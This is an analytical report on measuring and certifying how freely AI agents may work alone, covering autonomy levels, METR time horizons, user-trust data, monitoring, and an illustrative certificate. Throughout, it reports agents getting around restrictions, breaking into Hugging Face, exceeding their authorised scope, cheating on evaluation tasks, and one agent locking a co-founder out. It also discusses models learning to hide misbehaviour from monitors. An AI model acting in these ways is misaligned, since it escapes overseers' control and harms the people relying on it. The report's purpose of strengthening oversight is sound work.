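Before releasing a new version, a developer can use field counts from the current one to correct the forecast. Suppose replaying the current model on its own conversations gives 12 failures per 100,000 replies, but the real rate is 36. The replay misses two thirds of the failures. If it misses the same share for the next version, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 should become about 30. This correction is also a projection, so the developer has to check it again after release.

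The developer should also decide before release how large a mismatch between the forecast and the observed rate would make it stop the roll-out. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. Since forecasts of this kind are often wrong by a factor of two or three, the developer might tolerate up to three times that rate. It could grade the first 50,000 replies and stop the roll-out if it found seven or more cases. If the true rate were three times the forecast, the chance of finding that many would be less than 2%. At GPT-5.4's actual rate, the chance would be 99.9%. A popular model produces 50,000 replies very quickly, even when only a small share of users has it, so the developer could finish this check before releasing the model more widely.

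A match between the forecast failure rate and the rate measured after release is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same grader labels the replies both times. If it misses half of the failures each time, the forecast will look accurate but the true rate will be twice the measured one. People therefore need to check a sample of its labels, including replies it has passed. Checking may become harder for behaviours that graders detect from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra system card that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the company now monitors all outside use that involves tools.

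A serious failure of a new kind should stop an extension even if it happens only once, because there is no forecast to compare it with. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, pausing internal access while it built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can interrupt it. OpenAI restored limited access after replaying a small set of the earlier situations. By 20 July 2026, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards.

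Tests built from incidents are good for checking a repair, but they mostly cover known failures. OpenAI built another such test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Zero failures in 100 attempts would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3%, and a different kind of obstacle could produce a different result.

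The developer also has to judge near misses by what could have happened. In OpenAI's replay of the long-running model, the new monitor missed some actions, all of which the company rated low in severity. In one, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. NASA made a similar mistake when it took comfort from shuttle flights that returned safely with damaged O-rings. If a timed-out command would have done serious damage, the company should count it as a serious failure when deciding whether to give the model longer tasks or more users.

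## AI agents: how long and how freely they may work alone

A developer can extend an AI agent's autonomy by giving it longer tasks or by having people step in less often. Evidence that supports one of these extensions may do little to support the other. A test can measure how often an agent finishes a four-hour task without showing whether the agent would respect a restriction that got in its way when nobody was watching.

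### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to work without its user. Their five levels are named after the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything and call on the agent for help |
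| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, share out the work and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Mainly the agent | Give feedback and ask for changes when consulted |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve important actions and resolve problems the agent can't |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log or switch the agent off |

An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a simple one that does calculations in the background all day has a lot. A high test score alone is therefore not a reason to move an agent up a level.

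The difference between levels 4 and 5 can also be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may misjudge which actions are important enough to need approval. A user who spends five seconds on each of 200 requests in a day supervises the agent for about 17 minutes.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own private tests.

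A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed, with a faster procedure for minor updates. For example, adding a tool that can alter a database would require renewal, as would moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person helps, at first only by approving or rejecting actions and then with more advice each round, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

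Setting an agent's autonomy level by how much help it needs fits awkwardly with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, because a more capable agent needs less help and so gets a higher level. It also leaves out what happens when the agent fails. An agent that reaches a required success rate of 90% without help counts as level 5, whether its other attempts end in an error message or a deleted database. Feng and colleagues accept that an autonomy case does not prove safety, and suggest including it in a safety case. Their renewal triggers cover changes to the agent and its surroundings, but should also cover incidents.

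Nobody appears to issue autonomy certificates yet. METR and the UK institute test models, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that access for organisations like METR still depends on company policy and that legal requirements for independent audits are developing only slowly.

### The time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

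METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. Dalal and his colleagues used the same kind of curve for the shuttle's O-rings, with temperature where METR has the logarithm of human time. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t),

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Taking the 16 hours as exact, these two points determine the curve:

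β = ln 4 / ln(960 minutes / 186 minutes) = 0.845.

For 99% success, the left side of the equation is ln 99, or about 4.6. The task must then take 1/230 of 16 hours, or about 4 minutes.

| Chance of success | Task length if the 50% horizon is 16 hours | Task length if it is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 19 minutes |
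| 99% | 4 minutes | under 2 minutes |

The 4-minute figure is only an illustration, extrapolated from a lower bound because METR reports no 99% horizon. It may be too high, because a longer 50% horizon with the same 80% horizon makes the curve flatter and the 99% horizon shorter, as the last column shows.

The shape of the curve is also doubtful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. If so, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on 4-minute tasks might do nearly as well on 30-minute tasks, and one that falls slightly short of 99% on 30-minute tasks might also fall short on 2-minute tasks.

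METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that faulty tasks would affect the result much more. If set-up mistakes made three of 228 tasks impossible, a perfect agent would score 98.7%. By the rule of three, an assessor needs about 300 successes in a row to show a failure rate below 1%. METR runs each task six times, but these runs are not independent trials. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

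### Why the long end is unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used for Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even if the five were independent trials, success on three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR's 95% interval for the model's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

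Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that for long tasks these times are more often guesses than measurements. In a November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate at which horizons double from model to model changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Earlier, in January, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when it changed its set of tasks (METR, 2026).

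Such errors largely cancel in the trend when the same mistake affects every model, so a forecaster can tolerate them. But they remain in each individual agent's horizon, which is needed to decide what that agent may do.

Cheating makes the results harder still to interpret. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those runs:

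| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | not given |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

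For a decision about autonomy, an assessor should count cheating as failure and also record it separately. Failing to finish a task wastes some time, but an agent that breaks a rule to finish one may also break a rule that protects customer data, and a higher success rate would not make up for that.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR released on 20 November 2026, added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The longer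 tasks address the shortage of long tasks that made values above 16 hours unreliable. The open-ended tasks show that an agent's time horizon for coding can't simply be applied to work that can't be checked automatically.

### Success on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, provides field evidence on the same question. It estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own:

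| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The curve for Mythos Preview gives a success rate of about 80% for a three-hour task and 70% for a six-hour one. The comparison is rough because the models and the methods of estimating human time differ. Real tasks are also less tidy than METR's, which come with complete instructions and automatic scoring.

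Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's comes from whose time is measured. METR's testers arrive without background knowledge, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A tenth of 3 hours 6 minutes is 19 minutes, which is close to his OpenAI figure. He still finds gaps of 33 and 41 times, but he compares the companies' data with a horizon extrapolated for newer models from a general index of capability, so part of those gaps may come from the extrapolation rather than from the difference between tests and real work.

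The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent could have a good overall record because its users mostly asked it to monitor training runs. If the company then let it work alone on code to run finished models, its success rate would fall to about a third of what the record suggested. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that seems finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so a company that counts tasks as successful when the agent reports them finished will overestimate the agent's success rate.

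### How much freedom users already grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from agents that outside developers had built on its models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. Runs at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models probably explain only part of it. Users may have become more trusting or chosen more ambitious tasks.

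New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These habits are compatible because someone who approves each action beforehand has less need to interrupt. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

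Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool uses by the outside developers' agents, and that only 0.8% of tool uses were irreversible. A model made these judgements from limited information, and a person may be involved without checking much. Even at 0.8%, a million tool uses would include 8,000 irreversible actions.

The study is good evidence of what users do, but their growing trust is not evidence that the agent is safe. One user's experience is usually too short to include rare failures. If an agent does serious damage in one session out of 10,000, a user has a 93% chance of completing 750 sessions without seeing it. Almost all users could therefore reasonably feel confident, even though a million sessions would include about 100 cases of serious damage.

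The users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group. People who had a bad early experience may have left, and those who stayed have learned which tasks suit the agent. Their record may not apply to a new user who copies their settings. Users also notice only some failures. A crash is obvious, but a security hole may stay hidden for months, and a user who no longer reviews each step loses the feedback that would reveal it.

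The record is also thin for the long runs that developers want to extend. Only one run in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes, so a million runs without an incident would include about 1,000 of that length. From those, an assessor could conclude only that the incident rate for long runs is below 0.3%, by the rule of three. The freedom that users grant can still help an assessor decide where to look. Interruptions are a kind of near miss, and a developer could review a sample to see how many prevented harm and how many only changed the agent's direction.

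### Two restrictions at OpenAI

OpenAI restricted two of its models in 2026, one while staff were already using it and the other before its release.

OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it got around restrictions. The evidence was a small number of incidents, with no failure rate. They were enough to justify the pause because the case for letting the model work alone assumed that it would respect its restrictions, and the incidents contradicted that assumption.

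The replay covered only a small set of known situations, but restoring limited access required evidence for a much broader claim. The several weeks to 20 July without a serious attempt to get around the new safeguards could support that claim only if they included enough long tasks. If the model had previously made one serious attempt in every 200 long tasks, it would have needed about 600 without one to show that the rate had fallen. Because the new monitor could interrupt the model, OpenAI would also have to count each interruption as a possible attempt.

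An absence of incidents can also mean that a model has learned to evade detection. METR was somewhat reassured by the bad behaviour it found in GPT-5.6 Sol, because the behaviour was easy to see and OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents. It wrote that it might become more concerned if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they could have learned to hide it. METR thinks tests before release can't determine whether this has happened, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

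The second restriction concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved its planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Here a projection from tests was enough to stop an extension before any public use.

It was reasonable to accept weaker evidence for stopping than for release. Suppose a model leaves its scope in five of 100 tests. The tests may be harder than ordinary work, so the rate in use could be lower than 5%, but the developer has learned that the model will sometimes leave its scope. Completing 100 tests without a failure would not have shown that it never does. If the model recognised tests and behaved better in them, the five failures would be more worrying.

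Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. He also quotes a user who said that an Astra 6.2 agent had taken control of his company's group of agents and locked his co-founder out of the main way of working with them. This single account can't establish a failure rate, but it describes the kind of behaviour that tests of authorised scope are meant to find. The most useful evidence about Astra 6.2 would be its results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, along with the number of attempts and any changes to the tests.

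Outsiders could learn that OpenAI had made these decisions and, in general terms, why, but they could not repeat the internal tests or inspect the logs. Even METR, which had unusual access to GPT-5.6 Sol, needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

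Longer access has not removed the problem. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast AI was speeding up its research, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence from their report. Anthropic said the evidence could have helped competitors. The same concern would apply to many details in an agent's safety record, but a company could publish how many long tasks the agent ran, how many times it tried to leave its permitted scope and how many of those attempts succeeded, without revealing how its models work.

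### An illustrative certificate for a coding agent

The following example certificate is for an invented agent and company, and no issuer uses its figures. It builds on the proposal by Feng and colleagues and adds limits on task length, a requirement for field evidence and conditions for withdrawal.

| Term | Illustrative condition |
|---|---|
| Agent covered | One version of the model, its instructions and its tools, in one company's test environment |
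| Highest level | 4, with the user as approver |
| Permitted tools | Read one code repository, edit a separate copy, run tests without internet access, and propose changes |
| Actions that need approval | Merging a change into the main code, installing software, using a password or key, and contacting anyone |
| Task length | Up to one hour of skilled human work and 30 minutes of running time |
| Reversible actions | The agent may act alone only where the company has shown that it can restore the earlier state within ten minutes |
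| Evidence from use | 3,000 real tasks, including at least 300 that take a person 30 to 60 minutes, with no attempt to leave the permitted scope |
| Evidence from tests | 300 different staged obstacles, with no attempt to get around a restriction |
| Valid for | The next 600 tasks |
| Suspended if | The agent tries to leave its scope or hide an action, even if the attempt fails |
| Reduced to level 3 if | A second reviewer finds six or more serious defects in 200 randomly chosen changes |
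| Lapses if | The model, instructions, tools or environment change |

The company would collect the 3,000 tasks at level 3, with the same tools and a person following the work closely. An attempt that this person prevents would still count against the agent. If 20 engineers each gave the agent five tasks a day, this would take 30 working days. If the agent made no attempts, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of attempts is below one in 1,000. For the 300 longer tasks alone, it could conclude only that the rate is below one in 100.

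One attempt in 1,000 tasks would still mean an attempt every two weeks at this company. The restrictions on tools and irreversible actions are meant to limit the harm when one occurs. The record is still needed, because an agent may find a weakness in the test environment. But 3,000 clean tasks can't rule out a rare but very damaging action, so the restrictions are needed too.

The staged obstacles are needed because most ordinary tasks never give the agent a reason to break a rule. An obstacle might be a missing password or a test that can't pass without a forbidden change, and in each case the agent should stop and ask. Passing all 300 would put its failure rate on obstacles of that kind below 1%.

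The limit of 600 tasks comes from the confidence horizon that Bishop and colleagues calculated for vehicle fleets. If the issuer is only 50% confident beforehand that the agent will practically never try to leave its scope, a clean record supports 95% confidence for a further period one fifth as long, or 600 tasks after 3,000. At 100 tasks a day, that is six working days. If those are also clean, the record grows to 3,600 tasks and the next period to 720. An issuer that could defend 82% confidence beforehand could allow 3,000 tasks at once, but it would need good evidence that the test environment holds.

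The certificate sets no required completion rate. A person reviews every change before it enters the main code, so an unfinished task mostly wastes time, and the company can decide how much wasted time to accept. Wrong code that passes review is more serious, so a second reviewer checks 200 changes without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. Suppose the tolerated rate of serious defects is 1%. The audit would find six or more serious defects about 1.6% of the time if the true rate were 1%, and 81% of the time if it were 4%.

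To extend the task length to four hours, the company would need a new record of tasks that long, done while a person followed the work. It should not add a new tool at the same time, because it would then be hard to tell which change had caused a new kind of failure. A small edit to the agent's instructions might need only a shorter run of supervised tasks and a repeat of the staged obstacles, if the company can show that the edit is unlikely to affect how the agent treats restrictions. A new model would start again from zero, so a company that switched models every month would never finish the 30 working days. It would have to keep its agents at level 3 or keep each model for longer.

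Suppose that on its 400th task under the certificate, the agent finds a colleague's password in a file and tries to use it to finish a job. The test environment blocks the attempt and no harm follows, but the certificate is still suspended, and the agent returns to level 3 while engineers look for the cause. The company may add the situation to its staged obstacles, but to regain level 4, the repaired version also needs to complete 3,000 new tasks without an attempt.
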